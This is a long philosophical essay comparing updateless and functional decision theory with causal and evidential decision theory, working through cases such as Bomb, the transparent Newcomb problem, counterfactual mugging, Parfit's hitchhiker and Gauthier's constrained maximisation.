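A commenter on that essay identified a further difficulty with the note. Some people might resolve to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. If the predictor always left these people a truthful note, she would always be wrong about them. She could keep her error rate to one in a trillion trillion only by hardly ever leaving them one. Someone who defies the prediction in the transparent Newcomb problem makes the unqualified prediction rule fail in the same way.

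A revised version of the case, Bomb*, appeared in July 2026 and fixes these problems. Both boxes are transparent and there is no note. The predictor, Omega, forecast how you would choose on seeing a bomb in Left. He put a bomb there if he expected you to take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. In this situation he is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Right contains a glitter bomb, which will cover you and your living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. In the original case, taking Right costs 100 dollars, which would be of little use to the last person in the universe.

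Omega can handle people who like to do the opposite of what someone expects, because he predicts their reaction to only one sight. He could do this by studying your brain and deducing what you would do, without simulating you, which is a change to the original that one commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* proposed. UDT still recommends taking the bomb, unless burning to death is at least 10²⁴ times as bad as an afternoon of cleaning. MacAskill's description did have a gap, but filling it doesn't remove the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs.

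### Doubting the set-up

If you actually faced these boxes, you should wonder whether the story about the predictor was true. One commenter on MacAskill's essay said that you are more likely to have been misinformed about her than to be facing one of her mistakes, and so should take Right.

A calculation supports his argument. Suppose you initially think there is a one in a billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who places bombs by coin toss. If you would take Left, a genuine predictor would leave you a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, while a fraud would do so half the time. Once you see the bomb, the predictor is about 500 trillion times more likely to be a fraud than a genuine predictor who made a mistake.

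Since the suspicion is part of your prior, it changes UDT's recommendation too. If δ is the probability of a fraud like this, taking Left when there is a bomb is the better policy only if D is below about 200/δ. With a one in a billion suspicion, that limit falls from 10²⁶ dollars to 200 billion, and with a one in a million suspicion it falls to 200 million. Many people would think burning to death is worse than losing 200 million dollars, so they should take Right according to both UDT and CDT.

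So Bomb probably doesn't show that UDT would give real people terrible advice. But we can stipulate what the agent believes in a thought experiment, and the critics don't need such extreme numbers. Suppose the agent faces the 1,000 dollar fine and the predictor who is wrong 5% of the time, but has a 1% suspicion that the predictor is a fraud who tosses a coin. The policy of taking Left then costs 54.50 dollars on average and the alternative about 94.50, so UDT still recommends accepting the fine. Doubt about the set-up has a large effect in Bomb because the predictor's stated error rate is so small. Appealing to that doubt is a much weaker reply when the bomb is replaced with a fine.

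### Near-certainty

A more general objection is that nobody should ever be completely certain of an empirical fact, in which case Guaranteed Payoffs would never apply. MacAskill replies that you give probability 1 to any proposition that is part of your evidence, so whether you can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. He adds that a very similar principle could be written for near-certainty.

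He doesn't formulate this second principle, but it would work in Bomb as follows. Suppose you are 99% sure that Left contains a live bomb and give a 1% chance to its being a dummy. If D is the dollar cost of being blown up, taking Left has an expected cost of 0.99 × D, while taking Right costs 100 dollars. Right is better if D is more than about 101 dollars. Being blown up is far worse than losing that much, so the 1% chance of a dummy doesn't change the choice.

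This seems a good answer to the worry about certainty, but it reveals an assumption in the original argument. If you are only nearly certain, expected utility theory still has something to weigh, so MacAskill can't say that you should take Right because the theory has nothing left to do. He has to say that you should weigh only the possibilities your evidence leaves open, which UDT denies. The original principle relies on the same assumption, because certainty leaves nothing to weigh only if the worlds you have ruled out no longer count.

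### Arguing without neutral premises

Schwarz admits that his blackmail case isn't much of an objection by itself. He thinks refusing to pay would be insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

It doesn't follow that the two verdicts are equally good. Philosophers often test a general theory against judgements about particular cases, and a theory that conflicts with a very firm judgement needs strong support from elsewhere. Schwarz thinks FDT lacks that support. When a LessWrong commenter argued that what you would have done in other circumstances can matter to what you should do now, Schwarz noted that even this critic found the opposite view intuitively plausible, and said he had seen no convincing argument against it in the comment or in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. By this reasoning, defenders of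 UDT have to give a reason for following the policy that outweighs the verdict about Bomb.

But intuitions about cases don't all favour the critics. One commenter on MacAskill's essay said he found it intuitive to take the bomb. More importantly, the Bentham's Bulldog essay concedes that many people find it intuitive to take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids. Intuitions might therefore justify a ban on the most shocking sacrifices, but they can't establish a principle that also forbids taking only the million and leaving the 1,000 dollars. For that, the critics need the argument from certainty, whose main premise conflicts with UDT.

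People who would leave the 1,000 dollars but refuse the bomb also have to explain why they treat the two cases differently. They might say that the one-boxer has already received a million dollars in return for the sacrifice, while the person facing the bomb has received nothing. But by that reasoning they should also be willing to cut off the leg, since the person in that case has had thirty years awake in return.

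## The case for keeping to the policy

Defenders of UDT have to explain why an agent should care about outcomes it has already ruled out. Abram Demski's explanation, in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, starts from how philosophers describe these problems. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate. If only the agent's present evidence mattered, MacAskill could have left out the predictor and just said that Left will kill you and Right costs 100 dollars. CDT and EDT treat this shorter version as the same problem, but UDT treats it as a different problem with an easy answer, which is to take Right.

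### Judging a choice by the odds of facing it

Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor examines the agent, decides whether to fill the big box, and then shows the agent both boxes. The construction determines how likely each kind of agent is to face a full or an empty box, and Demski judges a choice by its expected utility under those probabilities. So the critic supplied the prior that UDT uses when stating the problem, and it isn't an arbitrary earlier opinion of the agent's.

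Defenders can therefore make MacAskill's complaint against CDT and EDT. Guaranteed Payoffs requires agents to maximise utility, and Demski notes that a follower of FDT could argue that CDT and EDT agents fail to do that in Bomb, because paying the 100 dollars has the lower expected utility on the prior. He also thinks a version of FDT could accept the principle for agents who were certain from the start.

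MacAskill objects to this standard on two grounds. He doesn't find it compelling to assess an agent by how well she does in worlds she isn't in, and he says that CDT and EDT could also do well by such a test if one chose the right worlds. Demski has a good answer to the second objection, since the construction determines which worlds count and by how much. The first is harder to answer, because a critic can agree that the construction gives the odds of arriving at the boxes and still ask why those odds should matter to someone who has already arrived.

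Demski answers with the comparison to a gambler who takes excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

As the critics' reply implies, a fair comparison would let the gambler see the dice land before he hands over any money, and leave him free to walk away. Most people would still expect him to pay, but they may be thinking of his promise, or of the person he would cheat. Without a promise or a victim, the only consideration in favor of paying is that nobody would have offered him such good odds if they had foreseen that he would walk away. Demski's comparison depends on this being a reason to pay, but doesn't show that it is.

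### A bet that only payers can win

Another reply to MacAskill describes a bet in which a good predictor offers to toss a fair coin with you at two dollars to one. If you call it correctly, you can demand your two dollars. If you call it wrongly, you can pay one dollar or back out. The predictor will pay you only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. The bet doesn't affect the rest of your life.

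| Policy | You call correctly | You call wrongly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after losing | Gain $2 | Lose $1 | Gain $0.50 |
| Back out after losing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The averages assume that the predictor is always right. Being a payer is then worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet.

Now suppose you called heads and see that the coin came up tails. You know that paying will cost you a dollar and backing out will cost nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying. A predictor who knows you follow the principle will never pay you either, so you can't make money from a bet that is heavily in your favour.

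Paying is the better policy only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. If she is right with probability a, people who pay gain a − 0.50 dollars on average, and people who back out gain 1 − a dollars. At 99% accuracy, payers average 49 cents and people who back out average 1 cent.

This is a much better example for the defenders than Bomb. The loss is one dollar, it happens half the time, and the example doesn't involve a tiny probability of a terrible death. It also shows a real drawback of Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that an agent can't accept a loss in one outcome in return for a larger gain in another unless someone enforces the deal. If the predictor held both stakes before the toss, even CDT would recommend taking the bet.

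Critics can reply that the example only shows the value of enforcement. Without enforcement, a loser who pays gives up a dollar for the sake of a version of herself who won, though she knows she lost. The commenter who proposed the bet conceded part of this. Most people consider only what their act will cause. The commenter thought that switching to considering everything that depends on the decision needed a justification, and that the existing case for it was less compelling than it should be.

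### Counterfactual mugging

Someone who takes the coin bet might owe the dollar because they agreed to the bet. There is no such agreement in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin and, if it lands one way, asks for 100 dollars. If it lands the other way, Omega gives 10,000 dollars to anyone it predicts would have paid. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov puts the average gain from being a payer at 4,950 dollars. Because the prize is so much larger than the payment, paying is the better policy as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

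Nesov rules out ordinary reasons for handing over the money. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit 1,000 dollars to a third party if it refused to pay. Such a contract would have made paying Omega cheaper than refusing. The offer is also unique, so paying won't earn Omega's goodwill for a later one.

In a postscript, Nesov also addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which both results of a random event can occur, in different branches of reality. If Omega's coin were random in this way, paying the 100 dollars might earn 10,000 for a real counterpart of the agent in another branch. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch, so in effect nobody gets the 10,000 dollars.

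One commenter defended paying by asking readers to imagine that the toss had gone the other way. Omega appears and says that it would have given you 10,000 dollars, but it simulated you and found that you would have refused to pay. You would surely wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, you were equally likely to hear this or the request for payment, so you should want to be that sort of person. The commenter concluded that if you want to be someone who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. Critics can accept that you should want to be such a person but deny that you should therefore pay.

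Another commenter tried to make paying feel natural with a story about a lottery. A company is selling 100-dollar tickets with a prize of 10,000 dollars, and only two tickets are left when it reaches your house, one of which must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. The ticket is worth 5,000 dollars on average, but it loses, and Bob would like his 100 dollars back. One reader agreed that you owe him the money. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to look after, and that you would like Bob to do the same again. Bob is also out of pocket because he did you a favour, whereas Omega has done nothing for you. Repaying Bob is attractive for reasons that Nesov had removed from his problem.

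A different worry is that some other being, called No-mega in the comments, might give 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have turned Omega down. Suppose you will meet one of the two, with probability p that it is No-mega. Paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. If you initially thought the two equally likely, UDT would recommend refusing Omega even after Omega had appeared. So UDT's advice to pay depends on a prior in which Omega is at least about twice as likely as No-mega.

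### The best strategy in a game tree

In both the coin bet and counterfactual mugging, we compare whole plans, as game theorists have long done. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses their methods to state the theory formally. The model is a tree with a single player, in which chance selects the next branch at some points, with fixed probabilities, and the player selects it at others. Every path through the tree ends in a utility. If the player can't tell two points apart, they belong to the same information set, and her strategy has to be the same at both. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree.

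Chance can't represent the predictor by itself, because its probabilities are fixed and the predictor's behaviour depends on the player's strategy. For counterfactual mugging, cousin_it therefore adds a point at which Omega's simulation of the player makes a choice. The same method gives a tree for the transparent Newcomb problem under the full-box rule:

| Point in the tree | What the player sees | What happens next |
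|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A full big box | The player chooses one box or both, and her choice goes to the predictor |
| Predictor's reading | Nothing | Chance makes the predictor read the choice correctly (0.99) or wrongly (0.01). She fills the box if she reads "one box" |
| Full box | A full big box | Taking one box ends the game with $1,000,000, and taking both ends it with $1,001,000 |
| Empty box | An empty big box | Taking one box ends the game with nothing, and taking both ends it with $1,000 |

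The forecast and the full box share an information set, so the player must do the same thing at both. The conformist's strategy is therefore best, and it averages $990,010 as before. Under the empty-box rule, the player sees an empty box at the forecast, and the rebel's strategy is best.

Game theorists often require a strategy to score well overall and also require each later choice to be the best one from that point on, even at points the player is unlikely to reach. In Demski's description, UDT drops this second requirement, and CDT's recommendation in Bomb comes from imposing it. If a player considers only what can still happen after she sees the full box, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. But a strategy of taking both boxes there also applies when the predictor forecasts her choice, so she will probably never see a full box.

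*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a short post, suggests why UDT looks strange even if it is simple. It describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as basically UDT restricted to one-player games with perfect recall, in which the player never forgets what she has seen or done. In those games, a player can follow the best overall strategy by making the best choice at each point. The tree for the transparent boxes doesn't have perfect recall, because a player who has reached the full box has already moved once, at the forecast, but can't tell this from what she sees. Defenders can therefore present UDT as the general theory and step-by-step maximising as a shortcut that usually works.

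However, the tree relies on the questionable assumption that Omega's simulation makes a decision of its own, and cousin_it acknowledges that some people object to this. In game theory, two points share an information set because the player can't tell which one she has reached. But Guaranteed Payoffs applies only to an agent who is certain that the box in front of her is real. If she could tell the real box from the forecast, the usual rules would let her take one box in the forecast and both in reality, for an average of about 991,000 dollars.

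Defenders need some other reason for treating the two points alike. They can say that the agent has a single procedure for dealing with full boxes and that the predictor's forecast depends on it. On this view, she can't choose one act for the forecast and another for the real box, even if she knows which is which. The tree then describes their view accurately, but someone who thinks the forecast is simply a fact about the past has no reason to accept that view.

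### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses a puzzle called Satan's Apple to arrive at a theory very close to UDT without relying on predictors. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Eating the whole apple would be worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

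Accepting one more piece cannot change whether Eve accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off accepting the piece in front of her whatever she does about the others. Under both CDT and EDT, she should therefore accept every piece, and she ends up with −9, although she could have predicted this.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the puzzle, don't think it shows that anything is wrong with these theories. They blame Eve's inability to commit irrevocably to a course of action. If she could, she would commit to stopping after some finite number of pieces.

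Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision. Being omniscient would also help Eve, but a theory's bad advice to ordinary people isn't excused by the better advice it would give to omniscient ones. He accepts that the excuse would work if no theory could save an agent who is unable to bind herself. But a theory can save her by recommending whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to.

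He calls this cohesive decision theory. It scores a comprehensive strategy CS, which assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, desires and options the agent might have:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic(w : CS) is the probability the agent initially gave to world w, supposing that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w. She should perform the act that a strategy with the highest score prescribes. The formula is almost the same as UDT's, and as in UDT, what she learns affects only which part of the strategy she should now apply.

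The theory has evidential and causal versions, which interpret the supposition differently. The evidential version recommends one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, but the causal version might not. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no commitment by the agent could have caused a different forecast, so an agent who cares only about what she can cause would have bound herself to take both boxes. Wanting to act as she would have bound herself to act is therefore not enough to lead an agent to UDT, because she must also take into account a forecast she can't causally influence.

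Other philosophers have defended sticking to a plan that one now has reason to abandon. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys their arguments. Some are about whether it is rational to reconsider a plan at all, and others are about evaluating the agent's way of deliberating instead of her individual acts. Unlike several of these proposals, Meacham's theory doesn't require the agent to have made a plan or to have any willpower.

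That matters for the transparent boxes, since the agent may never have thought about them before. In the discussion of Bomb under MacAskill's essay, one commenter argued that even a selfish person would want to bind himself to taking Left before opening his eyes. A proponent of UDT agreed, but wasn't sure how to answer such a person if he said that he hadn't bound himself and so might as well take Right. Meacham's rule provides an answer of sorts, because it applies whether or not the agent made a commitment, but this won't persuade someone who doesn't already accept the rule.

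Meacham does consider the more direct challenge of why an agent should do what seems reasonable according to her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. He replies that the challenge is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on her current probabilities, the critic has assumed the standard theory. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable. This is a fair reply to the charge of incoherence, but a critic could defend CDT in the same way. Meacham therefore needs a separate positive argument, and he says we should believe his theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct advice.

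By that test, the transparent Newcomb problem counts both for and against Meacham's theory. Before seeing the contents, a follower of EDT would expect to do better by always taking only the big box than by following EDT. Meacham considers this a defect in EDT, since he thinks a good theory should usually recommend itself. Demski likewise argues that agents following CDT or EDT would often choose FDT for later problems, while agents following FDT would choose to keep it. But Meacham also lists one-boxing in this case among the counterintuitive consequences of his own theory. His predictor leaves the big box empty for conformists, so the best strategy is to take only that box even when the agent can see that it is empty.

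Meacham concedes another odd result. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. Under EDT, that likelihood counts against going, so she should stay at home. The example shows a risk in scoring strategies as if the agent will follow them perfectly. Meacham claims only that standard decision theory has real faults that theories like his avoid, and he allows that the standard theory might still be the best overall.

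### Threats, promises and silence

Defenders can also point to policies that people already follow. A threat or a promise often works only because others expect the person to carry it out, as with the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker. But in many of these cases UDT and CDT both recommend carrying it out, because doing so has useful effects later.

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that an agent following CDT refuses to pay if Omega asks only once but seems to pay if Omega asks repeatedly, because paying now improves the agent's chance of getting 10,000 dollars in the next round. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such requests. Their willingness to pay in that case is no evidence for UDT, and it may make paying in the one-off case seem more sensible than it is.

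A commitment the agent has made also differs from one it only would have made. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) discusses a blackmailer much like Schwarz's, and suggests committing yourself now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. CDT can approve of this, since the commitment might prevent future threats. But this gives no reason to refuse if you never made the commitment and have already received the threat.

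Examples from ordinary life support UDT only when keeping to the policy no longer brings future benefits. One commenter on MacAskill's essay gave the example of refusing to answer questions about a crime. Suppose you don't want to lie. If you deny the crime whenever you are innocent and stay silent only when you are guilty, your silence will give you away. So you might do better to stay silent in both cases.

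For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that you will be guilty when someone asks. You lose 1 unit if you stay silent, because silence looks bad, and 50 if you are exposed. If you always stay silent, you lose 1. If you stay silent only when guilty, and the questioner knows this is your policy, your average loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Now suppose someone asks when you are innocent. If you will be asked again, staying silent now protects you later, so CDT may recommend it too. If you won't be asked again, you lose 1 unit by staying silent, and the policy would have helped you only if you had been guilty. UDT still recommends silence in this case, but Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it.

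Nuclear deterrence has the same structure with far higher stakes. A government threatens to retaliate against any nuclear attack. Once the enemy has launched its missiles, retaliating will kill millions of people and save nobody, unless it discourages some later attacker. Suppose that an attack does the government 1,000 units of harm and retaliating adds another 500. The chance of an attack is 1% if the enemy knows that the government would retaliate, and 10% if it knows that the government wouldn't. The average harm is then 0.01 × 1,500 = 15 units under a policy of retaliating and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units under a policy of not retaliating.

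But the government could also bluff. Its enemy sees only speeches, submarines and military exercises, and has to guess from these what the government would do. A perfect bluffer faces the same 1% chance of an attack and never retaliates, so its expected loss is only 10, and even UDT recommends bluffing. Retaliating is the better policy only if bluffing raises the chance of an attack above 1.5%. Bluffing could raise it that far if the enemy is modestly good at spotting bluffs. UDT would then recommend retaliating even in a last war, when there is nobody left to deter.

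## The view that the policy is rational but the act is not

On a third view, UDT's defenders are right about which policy is best, and its critics are right about which act is best. A government may be right to make itself the kind that retaliates, but it would still be irrational to launch the missiles in a last war. Guaranteed Payoffs remains true as a rule about acts. The benefits of being someone who breaks it are a reason to become such a person, but they don't make breaking it rational.

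### From the desert to the cash machine

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. Parfit (1984) told the story in *Reasons and Persons* without a predictor or any figures. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a great reward to take him home, where he can pay her. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

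Deciding to keep his promise would get the man home, but Parfit argues that he can't simply decide this, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. To sincerely decide to pay, the man must believe that he will stop being someone who is never self-denying.

Later versions replace the blush with a forecast and put the traveller's life at stake. Suppose the driver wants 1,000 dollars from a cash machine in the city, and her forecasts of whether the traveller will pay are right 99% of the time. Let survival be worth 1,000,000 dollars to him, and death nothing. If he is disposed to pay, he gets a lift 99% of the time and pays for it, so his expected payoff is 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 dollars. If he is disposed to keep the money, he gets a lift only when the driver makes a mistake, so his expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 dollars.

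| What we assess | Paying | Keeping the money | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| His disposition, in the desert | 989,010 | 10,000 | Paying, by 979,010 |
| His act, at the cash machine | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Keeping the money, by 1,000 |

Everyone can accept these figures. On the third view, the value of the disposition determines what sort of person he should be, and the value of the act determines what he should do.

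### Rational irrationality

Parfit was discussing the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. The hitchhiker seems to be a problem for this theory, because someone who always follows it gets stuck in the desert. But the theory also applies to changing your own motives. If the man could make himself trustworthy, that would be better for him, so it would be irrational not to. Parfit compares a man who fails to do so to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies through no fault of the doctor's.

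On this theory, it is therefore rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. To show that this is no defect, Parfit describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Handing over the gold probably won't save them, since the robber has reason to kill the witnesses. The man drinks a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because it was rational for the man to take a drug that makes him act irrationally.

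It can happen without drugs. Kate is a writer who thinks that only happiness is good for her. She cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about the books, and then her work would bore her. She overworks freely and believes it is irrational each time. But losing the motive that makes her do it would also be irrational, so she says that she is not irrational even though her acts are.

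MacAskill generalises the idea in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under his global expected utility theory, the right act, character, motive, rule or anything else we can evaluate is whichever one maximises expected utility. He favours the causal version, global CDT, under which the traveller should be a person who pays but should not pay.

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assess acts indirectly, by asking which decision procedure would bring an agent the most utility and then calling an act right if it conforms to that procedure. Some moral philosophers similarly choose a set of rules for its good consequences and call an act right if it follows the rules, even where breaking them would do more good. Global CDT instead assesses the procedure and the act separately, each by its own consequences.

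He also objects to the phrase "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act isn't, so no single thing is both. But Parfit says the same about the traveller and the robber's victim, so this particular disagreement is only about a label.

The cases of Kate and the robber's victim support the third view less than they seem to, because their acts can be irrational according to UDT too. Kate enjoys her work because she cares about it, and the long hours add nothing to her enjoyment. A policy of caring just as much and stopping earlier would be better if she could follow it. In Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the robber sees his victim take the drug and knows what it does, so the victim's crazy acts achieve nothing further, and UDT gives him no reason to perform them. The hitchhiker's case is different because the driver predicts the payment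 itself. Someone could accept everything Parfit says about Kate and still think the hitchhiker should pay.

### Agents who cannot bind themselves

If keeping the money is rational, one explanation for why rational travellers do so badly is that they can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a man in Purgatory whom God offers one day in Hell followed by two in Heaven. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven in return for another day in Hell, and repeats this offer every evening. Each deal improves on the last, so the man always accepts and spends eternity in Hell.

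If he could bind himself to stop after ten deals, he would have ten days in Hell and then twenty in Heaven. Each of his choices is rational, and Arntzenius and his co-authors don't conclude that the pattern is irrational. They argue that a rule about whole patterns would have "no motivational force", because a person only ever faces a particular decision at a particular time. On their view, if each of those decisions is rational, there are no decision-theoretic grounds for criticizing the person who makes them.

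UDT doesn't offer a neat solution either, because no policy is best. Stopping after eleven deals is better than stopping after ten, and stopping after twelve is better still. UDT can at least rule out never stopping.

The traveller in the desert has a simpler problem, which he could solve with a device that makes him lose 5,000 dollars if he reaches the city and doesn't pay the driver. Paying would then be cheaper at the cash machine, so even a follower of CDT would pay. The driver would foresee this and give him a lift. The device would be worth up to 979,010 dollars to him, the difference in value between the two dispositions. On the binding view, a traveller without such a device is unlucky but has made no mistake.

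This excuse is narrower than Parfit's. Parfit thinks that a traveller who could make himself trustworthy, and doesn't, has acted irrationally in the desert. The excuse based on binding applies only if he had no way to change what he would later do. Meacham suggests we should reject even this excuse.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz suggests getting the benefits another way, by changing the agent's preferences. His example is a prisoner, Twinky, whose clone is in the next cell. If both confess, they serve five years each. If both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Whatever her clone does, a selfish Twinky does better by confessing. But suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone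 confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so CDT now supports it.

The same change would rescue the traveller. If cheating the driver would feel as bad to him as losing 2,000 dollars, he does better by paying the 1,000, and a driver who can tell this will pick him up. Like the proud blackmail victim, he suffers no sure loss. Schwarz thinks we may have developed pride and concern for others in roughly this way, since situations with the structure of blackmail and the prisoners' dilemma have been common in our history.

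Preferences are less flexible than policies, however. If a blackmailer threatens everyone, whether or not they would pay, then refusing him deters nothing, and UDT recommends paying the dollar he demands. Someone whose pride makes her prefer ruin to paying will still refuse. She gets what she wants, but an engineer who gave her this pride to protect her money chose badly, because she loses more than a dollar by refusing.

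Schwarz admits that an agent who cares about others would still two-box when both boxes are transparent, though he thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours. An engineer could handle that case too, by making the agent want above all to follow the policy that was best on its prior. Such an agent would do everything UDT recommends and never violate Guaranteed Payoffs. So the principle rules out behaviour only once we have specified what the agent wants. In the disputed cases, the agent wants only the money, or its life, and doesn't care about following a policy for its own sake.

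### Whether a bound agent still has a choice

It is puzzling to say that a precommitted traveller breaks Guaranteed Payoffs. If the precommitment really binds him, he has no decision left to make in the city. He goes to the machine and pays because he can't do anything else, and an act he doesn't choose can't break a principle about choices.

The answer depends on how he bound himself.

| What he did in the desert | His position at the cash machine | Guaranteed Payoffs |
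|---|---|---|
| Told his bank to send the money when he arrives | He has nothing to decide | Doesn't apply |
| Arranged to lose 5,000 dollars if he doesn't pay | Paying is cheaper | Requires him to pay |
| Came to hate cheating people | He prefers to pay | Requires him to pay |
| Resolved to pay | He could leave with the money, but won't | Forbids him to pay |

The puzzle's claim about the bank transfer is correct. In the second and third cases the traveller does have a choice, but he follows the principle in making it. Only the traveller who relies on his resolve knowingly takes the worse of two outcomes.

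Someone might object that a strong enough resolve also takes away the traveller's choice. On this view, if his character makes it causally impossible for him to leave without paying, it can't be true that he ought to. Parfit considers this objection on Kate's behalf and accepts that people ought to do only what they can do. But he says that an act is impossible in the relevant sense only if the person couldn't have done it whatever their desires and dispositions had been. The traveller could have left without paying if he had wanted to. If that weren't enough to make the act possible, and our characters determine what we do, nobody could ever act irrationally.

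An agent following UDT may not have taken any of these steps. It pays because UDT recommends paying, and the driver's forecast, however accurate, doesn't force it to pay. Its payment is a choice, so Guaranteed Payoffs applies.

### From a rational plan to a rational act

Some philosophers reject the third view because they think that if the policy is rational, the act is too. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that people do better as "constrained maximisers", who keep mutually beneficial agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. He thought most of us are too "translucent" to hide an intention to cheat, so others would shut cheats out of such agreements. On his view, as Parfit describes it, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for you to have, so the traveller is rational to pay.

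Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion with his theory of resolute choice, on which it is rational to follow through on a plan even after doing so has become locally harmful. Gauthier infers that an act is rational because it expresses a disposition it was rational to have, and McClennen makes the same inference from a plan it was rational to adopt, but Parfit denies that this follows.

Parfit's main counterexample is about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb, always carries out her threats, and uses them to make her neighbour work as a slave. The neighbour frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then she forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Ignoring threats was a good disposition to acquire, but Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the neighbour to act on it now and die rather than give up a coconut.

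Gauthier at first accepted that the neighbour should refuse. "We are unmoved," he wrote. He later weakened his view, and Parfit distinguishes three versions:

- **Version A:** it is rational to act on a disposition if, when you acquired it, you had good reason to expect it to make your life go better.
- **Version B:** it is rational only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better.
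- **Version C:** it is rational only if you have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now.

We can apply these to earlier cases by supposing that the agent acquired the relevant disposition before the forecast or the coin toss.

| Situation | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller is at the cash machine | Pay | Pay | Keep the money |
| A conformist sees a full big box | Leave the 1,000 dollars | Leave the 1,000 dollars | Take both boxes |
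| A rebel sees an empty big box | Leave the 1,000 dollars | Take both boxes | Take both boxes |
| Omega asks for 100 dollars after the toss | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| The neighbour hears the threat about the coconut | Refuse and die | Hand it over | Hand it over |

Version A gives the same advice as UDT here, if she was unlikely enough to lose her self-control and make the threat. Version C gives the same advice as Guaranteed Payoffs. Version B allows a sacrifice only when the disposition has already benefited the agent, which matches the intuitions of people who would leave 1,000 dollars beside a visible million but wouldn't take a box with a bomb in it.

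Parfit also has an answer to version B. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the neighbour's life, so acquiring the disposition was good for him overall. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Version B still implies that he should refuse and die. Yet even Gauthier must agree that it would now be rational for him to lose the disposition if he could, and Parfit thinks it can't then be rational to act on it. The leg case has the same difficulty, since thirty good years are supposed to justify a pointless amputation.

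Retreating to version C avoids the problem but gives up Gauthier's aim, which was to show that keeping agreements is rational even when we would do better by breaking them. Trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating. By the time the traveller reaches the cash machine, it would only cost him 1,000 dollars, and under version C he can keep the money.

### Whether the payment is a side effect

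Gauthier made a more direct argument in an exchange with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require those actions. The intention to retaliate deters the enemy, and the disposition to pay gets the traveller to the city. The act comes afterwards and contributes nothing to either result. Like Kate's exhaustion, it is an unwelcome side effect of a disposition worth having.

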